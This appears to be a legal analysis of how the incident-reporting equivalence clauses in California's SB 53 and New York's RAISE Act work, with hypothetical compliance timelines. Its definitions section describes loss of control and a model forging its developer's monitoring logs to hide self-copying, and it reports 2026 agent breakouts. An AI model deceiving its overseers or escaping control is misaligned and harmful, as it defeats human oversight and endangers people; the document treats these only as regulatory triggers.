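# Federal-equivalence clauses in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

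## What do the two laws require, and what is an equivalence clause?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both require the companies that build those models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each law also contains an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that a state agency has designated as equivalent.

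Both clauses cover only incident reporting, not the other duties in the two laws. They recognise only federal standards, so a developer cannot rely on European rules or another state's law in the same way. No suitable federal standard exists yet for either state to designate.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements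 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendment repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that closely follows California's. In the December announcement, which EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reproduces, Hochul spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", while Assemblymember Alex Bores said the bill went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because the definitions in the two laws match almost word for word but the reporting deadlines differ widely.

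### Which developers the laws cover

Coverage depends first on computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and is adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

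A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so the laws can apply to a company before it releases anything. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's definitions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, use the same two thresholds.

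Most of the RAISE Act's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but those with less must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report, describes the Act as applying to companies above that threshold, which could mislead readers about the duties of developers below it.

The RAISE Act adds a geographical test by covering only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company's headquarters location does not by itself determine whether the act applies, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A business does not become a developer merely by buying an ordinary AI application.

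By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update SB 53's definitions, including its thresholds. Its recommendations must align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. This link to federal law is separate from the equivalence clause. It concerns who the law covers, and the department can only recommend a change.

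### The main duties

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make a trained model work) and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. New York's list of topics, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), differs from California's only in small changes of wording. One difference that may matter in practice is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic,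 a phrase California's text lacks.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

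Some risks arise before release, while a company is using a model only internally. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose that other schedule and notify the agency, while New York requires the agency to agree to it.

The last main duty is to report critical safety incidents, and it is the only one the equivalence clauses affect. It applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. The states' reporting forms require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Incident reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws, but each state issues an annual summary of anonymised,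 aggregated information, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Each law imposes some duties that the other does not. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

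### What counts as a critical safety incident

The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and the definition leans on another term, catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following in that incident:

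- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars.

Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents. The examples here are hypothetical.

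1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Intruders copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards and use the copy to sabotage a water-treatment plant, and the water poisons several residents.
2. Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A model guides a group through the production of a nerve agent, and the release kills 60 people.
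3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent goes on running after its operators order it to stop, interferes with a hospital's equipment and injures a patient.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. During routine coding work, a model forges the logs that its developer uses to watch it, and so hides that it has been copying itself to outside servers. If the same thing happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, it does not count.

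Deception is the only one of these that a developer must report before anyone has come to harm. A theft of weights with no casualties is not a critical safety incident under this definition, however valuable the model. (SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition, under which a theft that leads to property damage is enough, but that definition does not govern reports to the state.)

This reporting threshold became a political question in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. If such an attack injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer probably has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom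 had asked two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November 2026, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Any such change would also alter the requirements that California has to compare a federal standard against.

### Deadlines, agencies and penalties

The two laws' reporting rules differ mainly in how quickly reports are due. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out New York's rules, and its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending act, sets out the penalties.

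| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) |
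| Enforcement in court | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's 72-hour period is shorter than California's 15 days, and it can also start sooner. It starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if the developer is still investigating. California's period starts on discovery, which SB 53 does not define.

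The 24-hour notice is separate from the report to the state agency. It goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency. Wiley Rein reads New York's law to mean that a developer that has alerted the police within 24 hours must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours. California's provision has the same structure, so on the same reading a developer would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days.

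Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that takes incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments. DIGIT, which the New York statute calls "the office", is a new body within the state's Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

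In both states, frontier developers below the revenue line have the same duty to report incidents as large frontier developers, but the civil-penalty provisions for failing to report apply only to the large ones.

### Deemed compliance, preemption and exemption

An equivalence clause works by deemed compliance, meaning the law keeps a duty in place but treats a developer as having met it if the developer meets a different, specified standard. Both laws already do this for a minor requirement. A developer counts as having published its transparency report if it includes the report's contents in a longer document, such as the system card that companies often publish with a new model.

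The other way to meet the incident-reporting requirements is to follow an equivalent federal document. The state agency may issue a designation, which is a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer may then declare that it intends to follow that document. Both steps are voluntary. Without them, a developer subject to federal and state reporting rules would have to comply with each separately, because both state laws make their duties cumulative with those under other laws.

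Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law without the state's consent. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. SB 53 likewise overrides, without local consent, any city or county law from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

An exemption removes a duty without replacing it. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university within that exemption does not have to report incidents to DIGIT, and it does not have to follow a federal standard to keep the exemption.

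The difference matters most when a report is late. Suppose a federal rule set a three-day deadline and a developer took ten days. If the developer had chosen the federal rule under an equivalence clause, it would have violated both state law and the federal rule. If Congress had preempted the state's reporting duty, the state would have no reporting claim to bring, and whoever Congress had put in charge of the federal rule would enforce it. An exempt university that took ten days would not have violated the RAISE Act.

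## How do the two clauses work, step by step?

California's equivalence clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 of the General Business Law, and most of its wording is the same as California's. Both clauses work in four steps:

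1. The state agency (Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York) adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A frontier developer declares to the agency that it intends to follow the designated document.
3. State law then treats the developer as having met its incident-reporting duty, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law.
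4. The arrangement ends when the developer revokes its declaration or the agency revokes its regulation.

Neither state appears to have amended its clause by late November 2026, although California may soon change the related duties. On 18 September, Newsom asked for recommendations on the definition of a critical safety incident in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which changed no statute. The recommendations came out on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include cutting the deadline for reporting these incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

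Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass before he left office. He still needed legislative leaders to agree before calling lawmakers back to Sacramento, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Two other AI bills that he signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern independent auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In New York, Hochul said in September that she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act, WRFA reported. A compliance guide that the National Law Review published after 17 November still gives the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

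### Designation and declaration

A designation must be a regulation, so an informal statement that a federal standard looks adequate would not be enough. The federal document must set reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state. An agency can designate more than one document, and a developer could then choose among them.

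Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, can make a declaration of intent. Neither clause prescribes a form for the declaration or expressly lets the agency refuse it, though an agency might add procedural details in the designating regulation. A developer makes the declaration once, and it covers later incidents until the developer revokes it or the agency withdraws the designation.

Each state designates federal standards separately, and a developer must make a separate declaration in each state. A developer could therefore follow a federal standard in New York while reporting to Cal OES under California's own rules, either because only DIGIT has designated the standard or because the developer prefers California's longer deadline.

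There is also no rule on whether a developer can declare its intent after discovering an incident. The clauses deem a developer compliant only "after" it has declared its intent, so a late declaration probably would not excuse a state deadline the developer had already missed. If the deadline had not yet passed, the developer would have a better argument that it could switch.

### Which duties a federal standard replaces

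A federal standard can replace only the duties to report incidents. The table lists the main duties and where they are in each law.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Can a designated federal standard replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | 22757.13(c)(1) | 1422(3)(a) | Yes |
| Give 24-hour notice of an imminent danger | All frontier developers | 22757.13(c)(2) | 1422(3)(b) | Probably |
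| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | 22757.12 | 1421 | No |
| Publish transparency reports | All frontier developers | 22757.12 | 1421 | No |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | 22757.12(d) | 1422(2) | No |

A California developer that meets the federal standard counts as complying with "this section", while a New York developer that does so counts as complying with "subdivision three". These descriptions of scope differ because the two states arranged their laws differently, though California's phrase sounds broader.

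New York put the duty to send internal-use summaries in section 1422, which also contains the incident-reporting duty. If New York had copied California's phrase "this section", a developer following a federal incident rule could have claimed it no longer had to send the summaries. New York's clause prevents this by naming subdivision three instead. California put the duty to send summaries in section 22757.12(d), while its equivalence clause is in section 22757.13. That section mentions the summaries only to require Cal OES to set up a confidential way of receiving them. The only duties it imposes on developers are the 15-day report and the 24-hour notice, so "this section" in California's clause has nearly the same effect as "subdivision three" in New York's.

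A large frontier developer that has declared in both states and files every federal incident report on time must still publish its framework and transparency reports and send internal-use summaries to both agencies. New York's Department of Financial Services has issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the summaries, according to the National Law Review. California's whistleblower protections and New York's disclosure statement requirement also still apply, because they are in other parts of the two laws.

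The framework duty still applies after a developer declares that it will follow a federal standard. A framework must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and a large frontier developer can face a penalty for breaking its own. If the published framework promises a report to Cal OES within ten days, the developer should change that promise when it switches to the federal standard. Otherwise it could meet the federal standard and still violate state law by breaking its framework.

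### The 24-hour notice

Both clauses appear to let a federal standard replace the 24-hour notice as well as the ordinary incident report. California's notice is part of "this section" and New York's is part of "subdivision three", and neither clause makes an exception for emergencies.

The harder case is a federal standard that has no emergency notice. If a designated federal rule required only one report, due within 72 hours, a developer that filed on time would meet the federal standard. On a literal reading, it would also have complied with the entire state duty, including a 24-hour notice that it never gave.

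One could argue that the phrase "to the extent" avoids that result. A developer cannot meet a federal emergency standard that does not exist, so the federal rule would satisfy only the state duties for which it has a counterpart, and the 24-hour notice would still apply. The literal reading fits the grammar better, because "to the extent" refers to how far the developer meets the federal standard, not how far that standard matches the state's. But the literal reading would let a company stay silent for two more days while people were in danger, and it is hard to believe that either legislature wanted this.

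An agency could avoid the problem by declining to designate a document that doesn't require emergency notice. Until an agency or a court settles the question, a developer would be safer alerting the authorities within 24 hours whatever the federal standard requires, and neither clause prevents this.

### New York's copy requirement

The clauses differ most in what the state receives. In California, a developer that has made its declaration can send its report to a federal agency and nothing to Cal OES. In New York, a developer using the equivalence clause must also send DIGIT copies of any incident reports that the federal standard requires, "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities".

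A developer must send DIGIT a copy of its federal report at the same time it files the report. If it files ten hours after discovering an incident, it must send the copy then, even though New York's ordinary rule would have allowed 72 hours. The copy includes everything in the federal report, so if a federal form required technical logs, DIGIT would get those too, even though New York's own short form does not have to require them.

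Sending the copy is a separate duty and does not appear to be a condition of deemed compliance. A developer that filed its federal report on time but forgot to send the copy would violate the copy requirement but still meet its duty under subdivision three.

The wording is less clear when the federal document is voluntary guidance, because the requirement applies to reports "required by such federal standards". A developer might argue that voluntary guidance requires no reports, so it has no copies to send. This argument is probably weak, because the clause expressly allows guidance documents to serve as federal standards, and a developer that declares has agreed to meet them. It would also be odd for New York to receive copies under a binding rule but not under guidance that the developer chose to follow in place of New York's own rule.

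### What happens if a developer misses the federal standard

A developer that declares that it will meet the federal standard and then fails to do so violates state law. This matters most when the federal standard is voluntary, because the declaration makes it binding on that developer.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a possible example. In October 2026, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued voluntary practices for preparing for and handling AI incidents. A developer that disregards them breaks no federal rule. But if Cal OES found that the practices met the test for equivalence and designated them, a developer that then declared its intent to follow them would violate SB 53 if it failed to do so. A developer that had not made this declaration could still disregard them, provided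 it reported incidents to Cal OES in the ordinary way.

The violation provision may reach beyond incident reporting. A developer that meets the federal standard satisfies only its state reporting duty, but the violation provision refers to the designated document's standards or requirements without limiting them to reporting. Suppose a federal guidance document has one chapter on reporting deadlines and another on emergency drills. If a developer reported every incident on time but skipped the drills, both clauses, read literally, would make that a violation of state law, although neither state requires drills. An agency might prevent this by designating only the reporting chapter, if it has the power to designate part of a document.

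Only large developers face the ordinary civil penalties for such a violation, which are up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. A smaller frontier developer that declared and then missed a federal deadline would violate the law in both states but face no civil penalty under either provision. Under New York's provision, published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the law creates no private right to sue.

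Even for large frontier developers, New York's penalty provision does not cover every violation of the RAISE Act. It covers four kinds of failure:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document;
- making a statement that section 1421 prohibits;
- failing to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

A missed federal reporting deadline probably counts as a failure to report an incident as section 1422 requires, because the equivalence clause is part of that section. A missing copy probably counts as a failure to transmit a required document. A skipped emergency drill fits none of the four grounds for a civil penalty unless the company had promised the drill in its framework, so it could be a violation with no civil penalty. California's penalty provision follows the same pattern.

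### A worked example

In this invented example, a large frontier developer covered by both laws discovers at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that an AI agent has escaped its operators' control and injured a hospital patient. The developer had no earlier reason to suspect an incident. It has already shut the agent down and nobody is still in danger, so the 24-hour notice does not apply. A binding federal rule allows 72 hours from discovery to report to a federal agency, and both Cal OES and DIGIT have designated that rule.

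| Recipient | If the developer has not declared in either state | If the developer has declared in both states |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Cal OES | Report by 16 March | Nothing |
| DIGIT | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Copy of the federal report, at the same time as the original |

Without a declaration, the developer has to file three reports. If it has declared in both states, it writes one report and sends it to two places. If it has declared only in New York, it sends the federal report and the copy by 4 March, then files a separate report with Cal OES by 16 March.

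Now suppose that the developer does not file its federal report until 5 March, the fifth day counting 1 March as the first. It has broken the federal rule, whether or not it has made a declaration in California. If it has not declared, it has not yet violated California law, because it has until 16 March to report to Cal OES. If it has declared, the late federal report also violates California law, even though eleven days of the state's 15-day period remain.

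In New York, a developer that reported on 5 March would have missed DIGIT's 72-hour deadline if it had not declared, and the federal deadline if it had. A developer that had declared in both states could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each, assuming this was its first violation in New York, as well as any federal penalty.

The developer might try to protect itself in California by sending Cal OES an ordinary report before 16 March. That would answer a claim that it had failed to report the incident within 15 days. It would not clearly answer the claim that it had missed the federal standard, since the clause makes that failure a violation in its own right. The developer could still argue that it should not be penalized, because it had reported the incident to the state within 15 days.

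A declaration therefore has fewer drawbacks for a developer in New York than in California. In New York, the developer in this example has 72 hours to report with or without a declaration, and declaring spares it a separate form. In California, declaring spares it one short report, but it can then violate state law twelve days before the ordinary deadline. If the federal rule is binding, the developer has to meet the earlier date anyway, and the main drawback of declaring is that one late report breaks two laws instead of one. If the federal document is voluntary guidance, the developer gives up the extra twelve days by choice.

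This would change if California adopted the proposed 48-hour deadline and counted it from discovery. An ordinary report to Cal OES would then be due at 9 a.m. on 3 March, a day before the federal report. A developer would gain time by declaring, as long as Cal OES still regarded the 72-hour rule as equivalent.

### How deemed compliance ends

Deemed compliance lasts until the developer tells the agency that it is revoking its declaration, or until the agency revokes the designating regulation. An agency must revoke the regulation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions for designation. A developer does not need a reason to revoke its declaration, and neither clause requires a notice period.

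The clauses have no transitional rule for incidents already under way when an agency revokes a designation. This could be a problem in New York, where the state's clock can start before a federal one. Suppose the developer in the example had learned enough by 9 a.m. on 26 February to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, but confirmed it only on 1 March. If the federal clock started on confirmation, the federal report would still be due on 4 March, but New York's ordinary deadline would have passed on 1 March. If DIGIT revoked the designation on 2 March, the developer would again be subject to the state rule and would already have missed its deadline, even though it had been following the federal rule. DIGIT could avoid this by delaying the revocation's effective date.

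A developer could also revoke its own declaration during an incident. Suppose the developer realises on 3 March that it cannot finish its federal report by the next morning. If it revokes its California declaration that afternoon, the ordinary duty to report to Cal OES applies again, with a deadline of 16 March. It will still break the binding federal rule on 4 March, but it may avoid violating California law. Revoking its New York declaration would not give it more time, because DIGIT's deadline is also 9 a.m. on 4 March.

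Neither clause settles whether a developer can revoke its declaration after it has missed the federal deadline. Suppose the developer misses the 4 March deadline, revokes its California declaration on 5 March, and reports to Cal OES on 10 March. It could argue that only California's ordinary rule now applies and that it has met that rule. The counterargument seems stronger. The declaration was still in force on 4 March, so the violation had already happened, and nothing in the clause makes a revocation retroactive. If revoking erased the violation, any developer that had declared in California could miss a 72-hour federal deadline and avoid the consequences under state law by revoking and reporting to Cal OES within 15 days.

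## Who decides that a federal standard is equivalent?

Cal OES decides for California and DIGIT decides for New York. Each must act by regulation, and neither has to follow the other.

Nobody else can make the decision. A developer that skips its state report because it has already reported to a federal agency under an undesignated rule has no defence under the equivalence clause, even if it can show that the federal rule is stricter than the state's. A federal agency can write a rule with the two state laws in mind, but it cannot designate that rule as equivalent in either state. The state attorneys general bring the penalty cases, but they cannot designate a federal rule either.

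Both agencies answer to a governor. Cal OES is part of the California governor's office. Under the amended RAISE Act, DIGIT reports to New York's superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. A new governor could therefore change a state's approach to federal standards even if the statute stayed the same.

### "May" designate, "shall" revoke

Under both California's clause (Counsel Stack's copy) and New York's (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), the agency "may" designate a federal document, but it "shall" revoke the designating regulation if the conditions for designation are no longer met.

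The word "may" lets the agency refuse even a federal standard that plainly passes the test. California's Cal OES has more reason to refuse than New York's DIGIT, because only New York's clause requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. Neither statute requires the agency to look for suitable federal documents or sets a deadline for considering new ones. If an agency never acts, developers keep reporting to the state as usual.

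A failure to revoke could do more harm, because developers would still be deemed compliant even if the federal standard had stopped meeting the conditions months earlier. Suppose Cal OES designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and California then cut its own deadline to 48 hours, as the November recommendations propose. If Cal OES concluded that the federal rule was no longer close enough, it would have to revoke the designation. Until it did, a developer that had declared could take 72 hours while its competitors had 48.

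The word "shall" creates a duty that a court can enforce, but carrying out that duty still involves judgement. A court could order Cal OES to decide whether 72 hours remained equivalent to 48, but it would be more reluctant to dictate the answer. If the federal government had repealed the designated rule without replacing it, the decision would require much less judgement.

### From proposal to effective date

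A designation has to go through the state's ordinary procedure for making regulations, which is set out in the Government Code in California and the State Administrative Procedure Act in New York.

| Step | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | California Regulatory Notice Register (section 11346.4) | State Register (section 202) |
| Written comments | At least 45 days | At least 60 days |
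| Hearing | Required if an interested person asks at least 15 days before comments close (section 11346.8) | Optional unless another statute requires one |
| Substantial changes to the proposal | 15 more days for comment, or a new 45-day notice if the change was not foreseeable | 45 more days for comment |
| Time limit | One year from notice to submit the file for review | One year from notice, or longer if the agency publishes a revised proposal |
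| Outside legal review | Office of Administrative Law, within 30 working days (section 11349.3) | No outside body with a general power to disapprove |
| Effective date | Usually the next of four quarterly dates (section 11343.4) | Usually when notice of adoption appears in the State Register (section 203) |

According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*, a state agency must publish its reasons and an estimate of the economic effects along with the text of a proposed regulation. It must also respond to every relevant, timely comment. Cal OES would therefore have to explain why it considered a federal rule equivalent and respond to timely comments arguing that the rule was too weak.

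The Office of Administrative Law (OAL), a separate state agency, then reviews the file. Among other things, it checks whether Cal OES had authority to make the regulation. A designation should pass this test easily, because *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 1 § 14* (2024) accepts as authority a statute that expressly permits the regulation. OAL also checks that the regulation is consistent with the statute, and could reject the designation of a document with no reporting standards. On closer questions, it cannot substitute its own judgement for Cal OES's on the substance of the rule.

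In a hypothetical timetable, Cal OES publishes its notice on 5 February 2027 and comments close on 22 March. Cal OES responds to the comments quickly and sends the file to OAL on 12 April. OAL takes its full 30 working days, approves the regulation on 24 May and files it with the Secretary of State. Regulations filed between 1 March and 31 May normally take effect on 1 July, so the designation would take effect almost five months after the notice. If the regulation were filed in June, the normal date would be 1 October, although Cal OES could request an earlier one by showing good cause. If Cal OES used nearly all of the year it is allowed, developers might not be able to rely on the designation until July 2028.

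DIGIT could finish in about three months if it received few comments and made no substantial changes. Neither timetable includes the work before the notice, and that work has no time limit. The two designations could easily take effect months apart, even if both agencies started on the same day and agreed on everything.

Revoking a designation takes just as long as making one, because repealing a regulation normally requires the same procedure as adopting it. This delay makes it harder for an agency to fulfill its duty to revoke a designation when the standard has become too weak. Both states have faster emergency procedures, in section 11346.1 of California's Government Code and section 202(6) of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, but the agency has to show an urgent need. An agency could also write the designation so that it ends on a set date or when the federal document changes.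 It is unclear whether an automatic ending would satisfy the duty to "revoke", but it would avoid months of deemed compliance under a standard that no longer qualified.

### Petitions and court challenges

In California, any interested person can petition an agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. Under section 11340.6 of the Government Code, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the petition must state what the person wants, why, and the agency's authority to do it. A developer could ask Cal OES to designate a federal rule, and an advocacy group could ask it to repeal a designation. The agency does not have to grant the petition, but within 30 days it must either deny it in writing with reasons or schedule a public hearing, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 11340.7* (2026). Any interested person can ask the agency to reconsider a denial.

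New York's act appears to contain no comparable right. Section 204 lets anyone ask an agency for a declaratory ruling on how an existing rule or statute applies. Such a ruling is not a regulation, so DIGIT could not use one to designate a federal standard. A developer can still ask DIGIT in writing for a designation, but the act sets no general deadline for a reply.

After Cal OES makes a designation, an opponent can ask a court to declare it invalid under section 11350 of the Government Code. They might argue that Cal OES skipped a required step, that the evidence did not support the regulation, or that the federal document fails the statutory test. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 15 § 2027* (2024), a regulation about another California board, likewise directs people seeking court review to an action for declaratory relief. In New York, section 205 of the State Administrative Procedure Act provides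 for judicial review of rules. A challenger who claims that a rule is arbitrary or legally mistaken usually brings a proceeding under Article 78 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, which generally must be started within four months.

A refusal to designate is harder to challenge, because both statutes leave the choice to the agency. A California court can review a refusal under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure, but it would normally ask only whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful. If Cal OES rejected a developer's petition because it wrongly believed that a federal rule must require reports to be sent to California, a court could order it to reconsider, since SB 53 expressly provides that the rule need not do so. If Cal OES refused because it wanted to receive the reports itself, the developer would probably lose. An Article 78 case against DIGIT would be similarly difficult.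 New York courts also generally require challengers to show that they were injured themselves, which could exclude an advocacy group that objects to a designation on policy grounds.

The clauses provide for revocation by the developer or the agency, but not for a court judgment that voids a designation. A voided designation presumably would not protect a developer's conduct after the judgment. A developer that had relied on the designation before then would have a good argument against a penalty, but neither statute guarantees that the argument would succeed.

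### If the federal text changes

Federal agencies amend their rules and can often replace guidance with little warning. When that happens, a designation could apply only to the text that the state agency examined, or it could apply to the federal document as amended.

California's rules point strongly towards a fixed text. Section 20 of the regulations in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Submission of Documents to OAL* (2026) covers regulations that incorporate another document by reference, making its contents part of the regulation without reprinting them. The regulation must give the document's title and date and specify which portions it incorporates. An agency can leave out the date only if a statute or other law requires it to adopt or enforce later amendments as well. SB 53 has no such requirement.

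The California legislature has expressly included later amendments when referring to federal law in other statutes. *Ca. Gov. Code § 22003* applies its references to federal law to "all amendments thereto now or hereafter made", and *Ca. Gov. Code § 31804* has almost the same wording. SB 53 has no similar wording, which suggests that a designation does not cover later amendments.

Cal OES could counter that section 20 does not apply because a designation merely names a federal document and does not incorporate it. That distinction looks weak, because a developer that declares it will meet the federal standard and then fails to do so violates state law. One could also argue that the duty to revoke would be pointless if the designated text never changed. But the duty would still matter if the federal government repealed its rule or California tightened its own.

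A deeper objection is that a designation that follows amendments might let a federal agency write state law. The California Supreme Court said in *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937) that a state may adopt another government's existing rules, but that adopting its future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power. In *People v. Kruger* (1975), a part-owner of a fishing boat was convicted of exceeding a federal tuna catch limit. California had adopted the federal limits "as such regulations may be revised or amended in the future". The appellate department of the Los Angeles Superior Court reversed his conviction, mainly because federal law preempted the state rule. Two of the three judges added that adopting future federal limits was an unlawful delegation, while the third preferred to leave that question for another case. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why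 Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) treated both decisions as current authority.

The objection is weaker for an equivalence clause than it was for the tuna rule, because the federal standard binds only those who declare that they will follow it, and the legislature has set the test that the standard must meet. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court upheld a proposed city ordinance that tied firefighters' minimum pay to pay in Los Angeles, even though others would set future pay there. The court found that the ordinance itself settled the basic policy and contained enough safeguards. Cal OES could make a similar argument, but naming a dated version of the federal standard would avoid the dispute.

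In New York, DIGIT would also be safer designating a dated text and adopting a new regulation when the federal document changed. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), the state's highest court struck down a law that made industry codes approved under a federal statute enforceable as state law. The state constitution also makes most regulations effective only once the agency has filed them with the Department of State, and DIGIT could not file a federal amendment that did not yet exist. Section 102 of the Executive Law sets further requirements for regulations that incorporate published material. When New York wanted its income tax to follow future federal tax law, it put an express permission in article III, section 22 of the constitution.

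Designating a fixed version of a federal rule can create a problem for developers when the rule changes. Suppose Cal OES designates a federal rule with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the federal agency later extends the deadline to ten days. A developer that has declared to California that it will comply with the designated rule reports an incident on the eighth day. It has met the current federal deadline and California's ordinary 15-day deadline, but it may have violated SB 53 because it missed the designated 72-hour deadline. It could have avoided this by revoking its declaration before the incident. Shortening the federal deadline to 48 hours would not create this problem, because a developer that met the new deadline would also have met the old one.

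Cal OES would then need to update its designation, and most updates would require another round of notice and comment. Section 100 of OAL's regulations allows a shorter process for changes that do not materially alter any requirement. Cal OES could use it if the federal agency had only renumbered its rule, but not if the agency had changed the deadline.

### What each agency has to work with

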